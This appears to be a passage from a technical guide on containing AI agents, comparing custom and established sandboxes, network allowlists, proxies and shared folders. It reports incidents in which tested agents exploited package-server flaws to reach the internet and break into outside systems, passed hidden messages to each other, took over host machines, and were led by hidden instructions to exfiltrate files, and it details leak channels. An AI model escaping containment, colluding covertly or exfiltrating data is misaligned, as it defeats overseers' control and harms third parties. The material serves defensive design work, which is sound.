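The start-up flaws fit the argument better because they came from the order in which Anthropic's own program carried out its steps. Even so, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than "never build". Custom parts usually contain the agent-specific rules, and nobody has much experience with those rules yet.

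*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a study from outside Anthropic, reports attacks on four agent products and at least one serious flaw in each. One product failed against every attack in the study, although its developers had written a formal threat model and built in some enforcement. Its security checker recognised one way of writing a dangerous instruction but missed equivalent ones. Elsewhere, minor mistakes defeated otherwise careful designs. The study shows that home-made checks often fail, but because the attacks targeted agent software and not hypervisors, it doesn't show how much better established mechanisms would have done.

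### Does software become safer with age?

Calling software "battle-tested" implies that it improves as people find and fix its flaws. Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security their priority. They traced each of the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the version that introduced it. Eighty-seven of them (62%) were already in the code when the study period began.

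Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The best-fitting statistical model estimated that the rate fell over the period from 0.051 a day to 0.024, or from roughly one flaw every 20 days to one every 42. This suggests the old code got safer, but people may also have looked less hard for flaws. The study can't fully separate the two explanations because nobody had recorded how hard people were looking. An earlier study by Rescorla had found no clear decline for three of four other operating systems.

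The improvement was also slow. It took at least 2.6 years for half of the old flaws to come to light. The model estimated that people had found 67.6% of them by the end, which implies a total of about

87 ÷ 0.676 ≈ 129,

so roughly 42 were still in the code after seven and a half years.

New security code had a higher rate of reported flaws. The version that added OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys had 33 per million new lines, compared with 8.6 for the old code. Ozment and Schechter note that people who look for flaws pay more attention to security software, which may explain the difference. A team's own proxy is also new security code, but those people pay it little attention.

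Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure over time, but recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws per line as OpenBSD, although it is also a mature program with a large developer community. A program's age is therefore some evidence that it is more secure than it used to be, but not much evidence that it is more secure than a different program.

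Recent AI models have weakened the argument from age. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years despite expert attention. It must have entered the code in about 1999, near the beginning of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Established software may still be safer, because its developers and the AI companies are likely to search it first, while nobody will search a team's private proxy unless the team arranges it.

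#### The honeymoon effect

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) gives a different reason to doubt that old code is safer. The study examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs and measured how long it took for someone to publish the first exploitable flaw in each, and how much longer for the second. If people find the easy flaws first, the first should appear fastest. But in 431 releases (62%), the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. The median wait for a first flaw was 110 days.

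Clark and colleagues call this grace period the honeymoon effect and attribute it mainly to the time attackers need to become familiar with a new program. In 77% of cases, the first flaw also affected earlier versions, so it was in code that attackers had already been able to study. When the first flaw was in new code, the honeymoon was almost twice as long relative to the wait for the next flaw. They therefore count attackers' familiarity with existing code as a reason not to reuse software.

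Attackers' unfamiliarity with a home-made component is a poor basis for a sandbox's security, although a team could take the previous point to mean that it makes the component safer.

Such a component may contain many flaws that nobody has looked for yet, since the honeymoon only delays their discovery. An agent can learn unusually quickly because it works inside the sandbox, can probe a component thousands of times and may be able to read its source code. A honeymoon that lasted months against people may therefore last only hours against a capable model. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers not to depend on attackers' ignorance.

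### What a team takes on with borrowed software

When thousands of products contain the same program, one flaw exposes all of them, and attackers can learn where to look from the same announcement that defenders use to fix it. A flaw in a private component harms only its owner. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommend minimizing the mechanisms that all users share and depend on. For a sandbox, the benefits of shared testing usually outweigh the risk of a shared flaw, but teams that reuse one need to apply updates quickly.

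Many products don't keep the hypervisor inside them up to date. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that one product hadn't updated its hypervisor for at least 471 days, and that another's self-hosted edition hadn't for 399 days. Customers of that second product's hosted edition couldn't find out which version they were running. The hypervisors' developers had released fixes promptly, but those fixes don't protect a product's users until the product includes them.

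How often a team updates determines how long it stays exposed to known flaws. If it updates every 30 days and flaws appear at random, it waits 15 days on average for each fix. Two flaws in two years would then leave it exposed for about 30 days. If it updates every 400 days, the average wait is 200 days, and the same two flaws would leave it exposed for about 400 days, more than half of the two years.

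Borrowed software also includes features the team doesn't need. In one microVM product, the default image gave programs inside the guest access to virtualisation features that few agents would use. Each such feature adds code that a hostile program can reach.

The software built around a sound isolation mechanism can turn off the mechanism's protections. One product built on runc always starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which disables much of what normally confines them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked seven common protections, such as a seccomp filter or a limit on the number of processes, and found that customers would have to change the product's source code to add five of them. A team that buys a sandbox should therefore review the software around the isolation mechanism as closely as its own code.

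In August 2026, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reported that a model with strong hacking skills escaped from a general-purpose virtual machine but did not escape from Firecracker in the time given. The security company advises choosing virtualisation software with a small attack surface, removing features the agent doesn't need, and installing updates quickly. Even a virtual display adds code that a hostile guest may be able to attack. Some Linux distributions keep old software versions for stability and copy individual fixes into them, which Trail of Bits now considers too slow for a machine that runs capable agents. It also recommends limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a fresh environment each time.

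A single test by one company can't show how much safer Firecracker is, and Trail of Bits says that more time might have changed the outcome. But the result shows that a team reusing a virtual machine also has to choose one that exposes little to attack, and then maintain it.

### What the builders of gVisor and Firecracker had

gVisor and Firecracker were once custom components themselves. Google and AWS wrote them because the existing options didn't suit code from strangers that had to start quickly and share machines. If nobody had built anything new, today's teams would have neither to reuse.

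Both companies had advantages that most teams lack. They could pay engineers to maintain the software for years. They ran large cloud services, where customers' code tested the boundary every day and a failure would have been very expensive. They also published the code so that outsiders could examine it, and academic researchers reported one of gVisor's recent flaws. gVisor also has continuous public fuzzing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no such fuzzing for the three microVM programs they studied.

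Even these resources didn't remove every flaw. Firecracker was about eight years old when both of its recent flaws came to light in 2026. A small team that writes a hypervisor in six months should expect to do worse.

Google and AWS also reused parts of Linux. AWS's Firecracker leaves the hardest part of virtualisation to KVM, and Google's gVisor uses seccomp to restrict its own substitute kernel. Other teams can do the same at a smaller scale by writing only the part that doesn't exist yet.

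### Sandlock: a small custom layer

Established mechanisms can't express every rule an agent needs. For example, installing packages requires network access, but the tests that run afterwards may not need it. A website may be safe to read from but not to write to. A user may want to see what a command would change before it changes any files.

*Sandlock* adds such rules to Linux with about 7,000 lines of code. At the reviewing speed assumed earlier, one person could read all of it in 35 hours.

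| Goal | How Sandlock meets it | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| No administrator rights | Uses Landlock and seccomp, which ordinary users can apply to their own programs | It needs Linux 6.12 or later, and refuses to start on older versions |
| Start-up in under 10 ms | Needs no container image or virtual machine | A program that attacks the kernel |
| Rules that can change during a task | Reports chosen system calls to the program that runs the agent, which can tighten the limits | Recognising a command by its name, since a hostile program can use another name |
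| Different limits for each stage | Connects separately confined commands, so that one can read private data and another can use the network | Misleading data that one stage passes to the next |
| Reversible file changes | Captures changes so that the user can inspect, keep or discard them | Network requests, which it can't take back |

#### How Sandlock divides the work

Sandlock gives the kernel every decision that it can make in advance:

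1. Before the agent's command starts, Sandlock turns fixed rules, such as which folders the command may change, into Landlock rules. It adds a seccomp filter for system calls that the command must never make.
2. Some decisions depend on what the command does later, such as which address it tries to contact. The filter sends only those system calls to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox.
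3. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself from that copy. The command therefore can't change the address between the check and the connection.
4. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the action.

Step 3 prevents the supervisor from approving one address and connecting to another. In 2003, Garfinkel catalogued this kind of mistake in tools that intercept system calls, and a team that wrote its own supervisor without knowing that literature could easily make it. Sandlock's code is short but reflects a lot of specialist knowledge, so a team that copied only the general idea might not get the same protection.

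#### What it costs

Sandlock added about 5 ms to the start of each command. A simple command took about 6 ms in total with Sandlock and 44 times as long in Docker, or roughly 264 ms. If an agent ran 200 short commands, Sandlock would add about 1 second overall, while in Docker the commands would take at least 50 seconds if each one started a new container. A team can avoid most of Docker's delay by keeping one container open, but then the commands share it.

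Network messages that go through the supervisor are slower. A short round trip between two programs on the same machine took 55 microseconds instead of 20. This is negligible compared with the wait for the model, but it could matter for a database test that sends millions of small messages.

#### What it still takes from the kernel

Sandlock relies on the Linux kernel as well as its own 7,000 lines of code. Its developers say that it isn't meant to protect against kernel flaws, and that "a microVM remains the right answer" for hostile code from many customers. Sandlock's limits on memory and processor time are also weaker than the kernel's control groups, so they are good enough for a buggy program that uses too much memory by accident, but not for one that tries to exhaust the machine.

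Sandlock's developers ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden folder and contacting an unapproved address, and all ten came out as intended. This shows that the rules work against straightforward attempts to break them, but not that the supervisor would withstand an expert looking for flaws in it. Sandlock is therefore a reasonable choice for limiting a careless agent on a developer's laptop, and it can add finer rules inside a virtual machine.

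### Airlock: a larger custom design

Sandlock's supervisor runs on the same kernel as the agent's commands. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent's limits could still hold if it took over the whole operating system around it. They put the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, and use the processor's hardware to isolate the machines from each other and from the host. All of the agent's file and network access goes through the supervisor's machine, which applies the rules and keeps the logs.

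Airlock reuses existing software where it can. Its supervisor comes from NVIDIA's OpenShell, both virtual machines run Linux, and they communicate through modified versions of virtio, the standard interface between virtual machines and their devices. Airlock still required about 12,600 lines of new code.

| New part | Lines added |
|---|---|
| Exchanging files and network data between the machines | 6,257 |
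| Signals that the host can't read or forge | 2,015 |
| Connecting OpenShell to the new design | 2,055 |
| Tamper-proof log | 1,731 |
| Checking file requests | 552 |

The smallest part of the code decides whether the agent may open a file. Most of the code moves requests safely between the two machines, which a team could easily overlook when estimating the work. At least three quarters of the new lines run where Airlock has to trust them, and it also has to trust the Linux kernel in the supervisor's machine. An attacker who controls the agent's machine would still need a flaw in this trusted code, the hardware or its firmware to control the supervisor.

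File operations and short messages slowed by less than 15%, but network throughput fell by half or more. These measurements come from a development board that imitates the required Arm hardware in software, because no commercial processor with that hardware was available. They are therefore only a rough guide to how a finished product would perform.

Airlock makes sense as research by Imperial College London and Microsoft. It addresses the problem of keeping the supervisor trustworthy after the agent has escaped into the host, which no setting in an ordinary virtual machine can solve. But few teams could maintain its changes to firmware, kernels and device software. Most would do better to put an existing supervisor on a separate machine, which gives some of the same separation without new kernel code.

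### Four questions before building

For each requirement, a team can ask these questions in order and stop as soon as it has an adequate answer:

1. **Can configuration do it?** The mechanism already in place may have a suitable setting. It may also be possible to change the task so that the agent no longer needs the risky access.
2. **Can an existing tool do it?** The tool should be designed as a security boundary, and someone should be releasing fixes for it. The team should also check that it can turn off features it doesn't need, and that the tool doesn't weaken the mechanism underneath.
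3. **How small can the new part be?** It should make one decision, leave everything else to established mechanisms, and refuse the request if anything goes wrong. If it has to interpret complicated input from the agent, it is probably too big.
4. **Who will attack-test it, and who will patch it?** The tester shouldn't be the person who wrote it. A capable model can help with the testing, but someone has to understand and fix what it finds. If the team can't name anyone for both jobs, it should choose a simpler design, even if the agent can then do less.

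#### An example: downloads without uploads

Suppose an agent analyses rainfall records from a public website. The site offers 1,000 files and lets visitors upload their own measurements. The team wants the agent to download files but not send anything to the site.

Configuration alone can't allow downloads while blocking uploads. Landlock's network rules filter by port number and an ordinary allowlist filters by destination, so permitting the site also permits uploads to it. If the team knows which files the agent needs, it can download them beforehand, share the folder as read-only and block the network completely. This needs no new security code and is the best solution when it is practical.

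If the agent has to choose files as it works, an existing tool might be enough. Every web request has a method, and fetching a page normally uses a different method from sending a form or a file. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, OpenShell's supervisor can check both the destination and the method. *Sandlock* can also restrict which parts of a site a command may request. However, most websites encrypt their traffic, so a tool between the sandbox and the site can read the destination but not the method. To check the method, the tool has to decrypt the traffic, and the programs in the sandbox have to trust a certificate that it issues. The tool can then read everything that passes through it, including any passwords.

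Even if a rule permits only download requests, an agent could still send out private data by putting it in text it chooses for the request, such as the page's address. The team can accept this and use the existing tool if the sandbox contains nothing private, but it needs something stricter if the sandbox contains customer records.

The new part can then be a small downloader that runs outside the agent's sandbox. The agent has no network access and can send the downloader only a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The downloader looks up the matching address in a fixed list, fetches the file and puts it in a read-only folder. It never forwards text from the agent, so it doesn't have to check whether an address is safe. The team can write it in perhaps a few hundred lines, use a well-maintained library for the web connection, and confine the whole program with seccomp and Landlock.

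Even this design can leak a little information. Choosing one file out of 1,000 can convey about 10 bits, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Leaking a 256-bit secret key would therefore take about 26 requests, and only someone who could see the site's logs would receive it. Limiting each task to 20 downloads caps the leak at about 200 bits.

| Approach | What the agent could still send | New code |
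|---|---|---|
| Put the site on the allowlist | Anything the site accepts | None |
| Existing tool that permits only download requests | Text inside each request | None, but the tool must decrypt the traffic |
| Small downloader that accepts only a number | About 10 bits per request | Perhaps a few hundred lines |
| Download the files beforehand | Nothing | None |

Someone must also be responsible for testing and maintaining the downloader. A colleague who didn't write it should try sending it negative numbers, enormous numbers, text and thousands of requests at once, and should check what happens if the website redirects it to another address. Someone must update the web library when its developers publish a fix, and update the list when the site changes. If nobody has time for this, the team should instead download all 1,000 files once a week and leave the agent without network access.

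## Controlling network access

Network access is harder to control than file access. Files belong to the team and do nothing by themselves, but a network rule gives the agent access to someone else's service, which may offer many functions besides the one the agent needs. Anthropic also warns that any sandbox that lets traffic out can leak whatever the agent can read. But few agents are useful without a network. A coding agent has to download packages, an agent that compares hotels has to read their websites, and almost every agent has to contact its model.

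Teams can reuse a hypervisor, but they usually have to write the network rules themselves, with little research to guide them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, found only one paper on controlling outgoing traffic, and that paper dealt with messages between agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that only some agents had even basic network filtering. In two of the incidents Anthropic learned the most from, the February 2026 exercise with the harmful prompt and a leak from Cowork, the data left through a path that the rules permitted.

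### Five ways to limit the network

| Control | What it can tell apart | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, since it refuses every connection | A necessary download and a leak |
| List of permitted domains | One site and another | Two accounts or two functions on the same site |
| Proxy that inspects requests | A download and an upload, or one page and another | Harmless text and disguised private data |
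| Cached copies | Stored versions and later ones | A good package and a harmful one, if the cache holds both |
| Firewall outside the sandbox | Traffic that uses the proxy and traffic that avoids it | Good and bad requests that both use the proxy |

#### No network

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on Kubernetes in which sandboxes normally have no internet access. If a task needs it, the traffic goes through an inspecting proxy and requires approval.

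An agent's commands can run offline if the agent loop runs outside the sandbox and contacts the model from there. A loop inside the sandbox needs a connection to the model provider, which may also offer file storage, web search and code execution through the same address. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a system for grading coding agents that puts a relay between the agent and the provider. By default, the relay forwards only requests for model output. Web search is easy to overlook because the provider's servers do the searching, so the search traffic never passes through the team's own proxy or firewall.

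Many tasks need the network only at the start. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex's cloud version runs set-up scripts with full internet access, then by default turns the network off before the agent takes over. The new network rules must be in force before the agent starts. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes a system that delays the agent's first command until they are. A hostile package could still use the network during set-up, so a team should add private data only afterwards.

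#### A list of permitted domains

Firewalls traditionally filter by numeric address, but the addresses of outside services change, so agent sandboxes usually filter by domain name. Claude Code's list of allowed sites starts empty, and each new site needs approval when a command first contacts it. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, Claude names the sites that each command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Approved sites stay open only while that command runs. This grants much less access than a permanent entry on the list, but it depends on the classifier's judgment.

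Ready-made lists are more convenient but much broader. Docker's *Policies* describes three starting points for its sandboxes: Open permits everything, Balanced permits common developer sites, and Locked Down blocks even the model provider until the user adds it. Codex's optional preset for cloud tasks contains 71 domains, including github.com and google.com. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict rules, uses 205 domains adapted from the default list for Claude Code's cloud version. If each of those domains offered only five functions, the list would permit more than 1,000, and probably no one has reviewed them all.

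The proxy may be unable to verify which site it is connecting to. By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the name the program supplies and doesn't look inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic warns that hostile code may therefore reach sites that aren't on the allowlist, and Docker considers this weakness inherent in such proxies. SplitBench's proxy makes this weakness harder to exploit by also checking the name in the message that opens the encrypted connection. It also refuses permitted names that resolve to internal addresses. Claude Code refuses names that resolve to the user's own computer, but allows names that resolve to other machines on a company's private network.

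A domain list also has to cover all the agent's tools. Claude Code's web fetching tool, like its file tools, runs outside the sandbox, so the domain list for sandboxed commands doesn't limit it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends applying the same network controls to web browsing, email, messaging and shell commands.

#### A proxy that inspects requests

*AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that the kernel can't distinguish installing a package from sending data to a stranger, because both appear as a connection to an IP address on the port used for encrypted web traffic. An inspecting proxy decrypts each request, so it can also check the URL, the HTTP method and the content.

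In *Avalon-M1*, rules can allow or refuse particular sites, paths and methods, and the proxy refuses anything that no rule allows. It gives a reason with each refusal, so programs fail immediately instead of waiting for an answer. Teams may not need to write such a filter themselves. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, for example, can restrict an agent to specific paths on a site.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its decrypting proxy's certificate had to be installed in several places, because some programming languages keep their own lists of trusted certificates. Replacing a proxy can also remove existing protection. If a team replaces Claude Code's proxy with its own, Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and check for local addresses no longer apply to traffic through the new one.

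Codex's cloud version can restrict requests to methods meant for reading. This stops ordinary uploads, but PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) notes that some online forms can receive data through a simple page request. Downloads can cause problems too. In one set of programming tasks in *Avalon-M1*, a public package server offered later versions of the agent's assigned project, and these could contain the solution. Fetching one would look to a proxy like any other download from an approved server.

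#### Cached copies

A cache can keep later versions of a package from the agent. The system in *Beam Model Technical Report* can send package requests to an internal copy or a snapshot of the public server. If the snapshot predates the solution, the agent can't download the solution from it. OpenAI restricts web fetches to its cache when its own staff use Codex.

A store of fixed, read-only files also gives the agent nowhere to upload anything. But many caches fetch missing items from the internet on request, so they need their own internet connection and pass part of the agent's request to an outside site. A cache also can't make a harmful package safe, although it gives the team time to check packages before an agent uses them.

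#### A firewall outside the sandbox

A proxy is useful only if traffic can't go around it. In *Permission Denied*, a firewall rule rejects any traffic that the agent's user account sends around the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent has started. SplitBench's firewall also restricts the proxy itself, so someone who took it over couldn't use it to reach the host or private networks.

*Beam Model Technical Report* reports enforcing network rules separately from the isolation mechanism, so the same rules apply to gVisor and to microVMs. A team can also replace either the rules or the isolation mechanism without rewriting the other.

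A firewall that allows all connections within one machine may be too permissive. *AgentBouncer* allows these connections because they never leave the development environment. But Anthropic warns that on a Mac, a local service that requires no password could act for the agent outside the sandbox if the user allows such connections. The rule in *AgentBouncer* is therefore safe only if the agent can't reach any such service.

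### How files left Cowork through an approved address

Cowork launched with a short list of permitted domains, which had to include Anthropic's own because Cowork needs Anthropic's model to work. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 14 January 2026) reports a finding by the security company PromptArmor that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to someone else's account in Anthropic's file storage.

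The virtual machine and the proxy both worked as designed. But Anthropic's address leads to all its customers' storage as well as to the model, and the rule didn't distinguish between them. Two days later, Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that the flaw had already existed in Claude and now extended to Cowork, and that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

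Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a filter for destinations. An agent given access to an address for one purpose can also use its other functions, which may include sending data elsewhere.

An allowlist entry can also come to permit more without anyone editing the list. If a provider adds file sharing to a service that previously only answered questions, every agent with access to that address may be able to share files the same day.

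Teams often can't remove the vendor's own domain from the allowlist, so it deserves particular attention. For example, the firewall around GitHub's Copilot coding agent always permits the hosts the agent uses to work with GitHub.

#### The repair

Anthropic's repair limits whose account Cowork can use:

1. Each Cowork session has its own token, a temporary credential that identifies it to Anthropic's servers.
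2. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts and decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service.
3. The proxy forwards a request only if it carries that session's token. A request with another customer's credentials goes no further.
4. The proxy also blocks optional instructions in a request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs that use the service. Another customer's key is valid on the server and is suspicious only because it comes from this user's sandbox.

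#### Another custom component

The fix is a custom proxy, the kind of component Anthropic warns against. But some custom work was almost unavoidable, because no general-purpose filter would have a record of which token belongs to which Cowork session.

The new rule is better than the old one because it requires the proxy to check only one precise thing, whether a request carries a particular token. But to find the token, the proxy must decrypt and interpret requests written by untrusted code, and a mistake there could let the wrong request through. The proxy also runs under the guest's kernel, so an agent that took control of that kernel could probably interfere with it. Checking the token again outside the guest would remove this dependence on the guest's kernel.

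Some organisations can use a ready-made control enforced by Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how a company's proxy adds a list of approved organisations to every request, and the servers then refuse accounts and keys from any other organisation. The list gives the servers information about a request's origin that they would otherwise lack. The proxy still has to decrypt the traffic and overwrite any list that a program in the sandbox has supplied.

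Tenant Restrictions would stop files from reaching accounts outside the organisation, but not colleagues' accounts within it. The session token also blocks colleagues' accounts. A company could use both controls, with the session token as the main limit and Tenant Restrictions as a check outside the virtual machine.

SplitBench's relay limits functions instead of accounts. If an agent needs only the model, a relay that forwards only model requests also blocks access to storage in the user's own account. Cowork may need some other functions, but a simple coding agent often doesn't.

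### When a package server becomes the way out

The network design involved in OpenAI's July 2026 incident was common and sensible. According to OpenAI, agents under test had no direct internet access and got their software from an internal package server, which ran Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog. The agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and from there broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that JFrog has confirmed a fix.

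Artifactory is established software, so a rule against custom components would not have prevented this incident. But Artifactory is a supporting service, not a security boundary, and OpenAI was relying on it to contain models during tests of their hacking skills, with some of the models' usual safeguards turned off.

Agents also misused the server by leaving each other messages. They didn't need to exploit any flaw, because the server let them write as well as read and many of them shared one set of credentials. Agents can pass messages through any place where one can write and another can read. Read-only access and separate credentials for each run would have made this much harder.

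OpenAI had found a serious break-in on the same server a few days earlier. On 5 July, the company took the affected system offline, blocked the vulnerable parts and limited what agents could request. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began using a different flaw to reach the internet. Fixing the first flaw had left the server connected to both the agents and the internet.

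A safer design would divide the server's work between two programs. A fetcher with internet access downloads approved packages into a store, and agents can't contact the fetcher. A simple file server lets agents read the store but has no internet access. An agent that took over the file server still couldn't reach the internet, provided a firewall outside that server enforces the separation. The disadvantage is that agents can't get packages that nobody has approved.

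#### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI first required a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment, blocked all outgoing traffic and removed Artifactory. Its longer-term plan assumes that agents may take over any single sandbox, service or machine:

- **Virtual machines for high-risk code.** Code from high-risk or untrusted models has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. During the incident, some agents had gained full control of the machine around their container.
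- **Two layers of network control.** One layer works at the sandbox and the other at the cluster, the group of machines on which the sandboxes run. Neither sandboxes nor compromised services should be able to change their own network limits.
- **Fewer and safer supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still contact. High-risk workloads can't reach the internet even indirectly, though some may read cached internet content.
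- **Alarms.** Separate monitoring systems look for attempts to get around the limits, for unusual volumes of traffic and for data leaving through approved connections.

The second layer is valuable because the first has already failed. One agent that had taken over the machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outer network controls blocked it. It got out only through the package server. The plan is meant to close such indirect routes.

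Two layers help much less if one mistake can disable both. Suppose each layer fails in 1 of 100 attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 attack in 10,000. Now suppose that in 1 of 500 attacks, an agent obtains an administrator's password that opens both layers. The combined failure rate is then about

0.002 + 0.0001 = 0.0021,

which is 21 times as high. Separate administrator accounts and separate software may therefore improve security more than a third layer managed in the same way. These figures are illustrative, and a persistent agent may also make many attempts.

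The remaining cache needs as much scrutiny as the package server did. In May 2026, agents used an earlier web cache at OpenAI to write to an outside site, so that cache did more than store saved pages. The new plan still allows live fetching for some workloads, case by case, under the same security controls. High-risk workloads would be safest with a cache that has no live connection.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's plan also includes changes to training and closer monitoring of the models' reasoning. The redesign would still probably have made this incident much harder to cause, because it removes the server that the agents used to reach the internet.

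### Cutting down a five-entry allowlist

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its online shop. The agent needs access to its model, software packages, the shop's code on GitHub, a specification in Google Docs and product photos stored with Amazon. Someone writes an allowlist with five entries, and the agent works well.

PromptArmor suggests several questions for each entry:

- Can anyone get their own address under this domain?
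- Can the agent send data to the service with someone else's credentials?
- Can it submit data to a place that someone else controls?
- Does an untrusted person or company control the domain itself?

All five domains belong to reputable companies, so they pass the last question, but each fails at least one of the others. The table groups the main functions behind each entry.

| Entry | What the agent needs | What the entry also permits |
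|---|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com | Model output | File storage in any account; web search on the provider's servers; code execution on the provider's servers |
| registry.npmjs.org | The project's packages | Downloading any other public package; publishing packages from any account |
| github.com | Fetching the code; submitting changes | Reading any public content, including hidden instructions; posting data publicly from any account |
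| docs.google.com | The specification | Reading other shared documents; submitting forms to strangers; changing documents |
| *.amazonaws.com | The product photos | Reading other customers' storage; writing to other customers' storage; contacting other customers' servers |

The agent needs 6 of these functions, and the list permits at least 13 more. The last entry is the broadest because the asterisk stands for any name. Any Amazon customer can get a matching address, so the company has in effect approved addresses controlled by strangers.

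The company can reduce the list one entry at a time:

1. **The model.** A relay outside the sandbox forwards only requests for model output and adds the company's key itself. Agents never hold the key, and storage and the provider's own tools are no longer reachable.
2. **Packages.** The agent reads from an internal store that contains only the versions the project uses. A separate program refreshes the store once a week.
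3. **Code.** A trusted program downloads the project before the agent starts and submits the finished changes for review. The agent itself doesn't contact GitHub.
4. **The specification.** An employee saves a copy in the project folder. This takes a minute and removes the whole entry.
5. **Photos.** If the photos rarely change, a copy is again the simplest solution. Suppose instead that the shop updates them every hour. The company can then replace the asterisk with the exact address of its own photo storage, and use an inspecting proxy that allows only downloads from the photo folder.

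Two live connections remain, one for model output and one for photos. An agent could still put private text in a photo request, but the request would go to the company's own storage, where an outsider normally couldn't read it. The model provider still receives everything the agent includes in its prompts, and no network rule can prevent this as long as the model runs on someone else's servers.

But with the shorter list, the agent can't search the web for an unfamiliar error message, and an employee has to approve every new package. If the agent needs live access to GitHub, the company may be able to restrict that access to approved accounts. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists such controls for GitHub, ChatGPT and Claude. These controls might not stop the agent from reading hidden instructions on public pages.

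Before enforcing the new rules, the company should find out what they would break. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* has an audit mode, which logs the requests it would refuse but lets them through. A few days of normal work in this mode might show that the test suite also contacts a font server. The company can then store the fonts locally instead of adding a sixth entry. Because audit mode doesn't block anything, the agent should work only with invented customer data during the trial.

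## Sharing files, loading settings and holding credentials

The network is only one of the connections between a sandbox and the host. An agent that sorts invoices also needs access to the invoices, the agent loop has to read its settings, and many tasks require a password or a key. Each of these connections deliberately lets something through the boundary, so even a perfect hypervisor can't make up for a carelessly designed connection.

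### Shared folders

Anthropic says Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only mode stops the agent from changing files, but the agent can still send their contents elsewhere if the network is open. The no-delete mode helps if an agent tries to delete 3,000 invoices by mistake. But the agent can presumably still erase the contents of each invoice, so the user needs a backup in that mode too.

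Links make it harder to enforce these limits. A symbolic link is a small file that stands for another file or folder elsewhere on the computer. A shared folder might contain a link called "archive" that leads to the user's tax records. If a program checks only the name, it finds a path inside the permitted folder and approves it, and the operating system then follows the link out of the folder. The program therefore has to find the real location before it checks anything:

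1. The user picks a folder on the host, and the program works out its real location.
2. The program compares that location with the folders that administrators permit.
3. The host shares only that folder with the sandbox, in read-only mode unless the task has to change files.
4. Whenever a tool on the host opens a file for the agent, it resolves the path again, checks the result and opens exactly the file it checked.

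Step 4 is necessary because the agent may create new links while it works. A team can test the check with a link to a harmless file outside the folder. If the agent can open that file through the link, the check comes too early.

The folder can also be too broad. Anthropic advises administrators against permitting the home folder, which holds login keys and the files that run whenever a terminal opens. Marking the home folder read-only stops Cowork from changing it, but doesn't stop Claude Code sessions in the same desktop app. On Windows, if a user connects a network drive after the sandbox has started, the file tools can reach it but shell commands can't, so a failed shell command is poor evidence that the agent has no access.

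Ordinary project folders often contain secrets. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists common files to leave out when sharing a folder, such as those that hold database passwords, cloud keys and package-server tokens. It also suggests copying only the source files the agent needs.

#### Working on a copy

*Tracekit Box*, which runs each agent job in its own Firecracker microVM, copies the project onto a disk for the microVM instead of sharing the original folder. The copy leaves out known types of credential file and the project's version history. When the job ends, the agent's changes come back as a patch (a list of differences). A program that the agent can't reach then approves or rejects each changed file, and the host writes the changes only if every file is approved. If the host detects that the user has edited one of the files in the meantime, it stops.

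This takes more effort than a shared folder, and someone still has to review the changes, but any mistake stays in the copy until then. Docker's *Architecture* describes a simpler option, a sandbox with no shared folder, for tasks that need no local files.

#### SharedRoot

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that on 23 July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed a flaw in Cowork that they named SharedRoot. Cowork had shared the Mac's entire disk with its virtual machine and relied on the guest's kernel to hide everything except the user's chosen folder. A flaw in that kernel therefore gave the agent access to the rest of the disk, even though the hypervisor was not breached.

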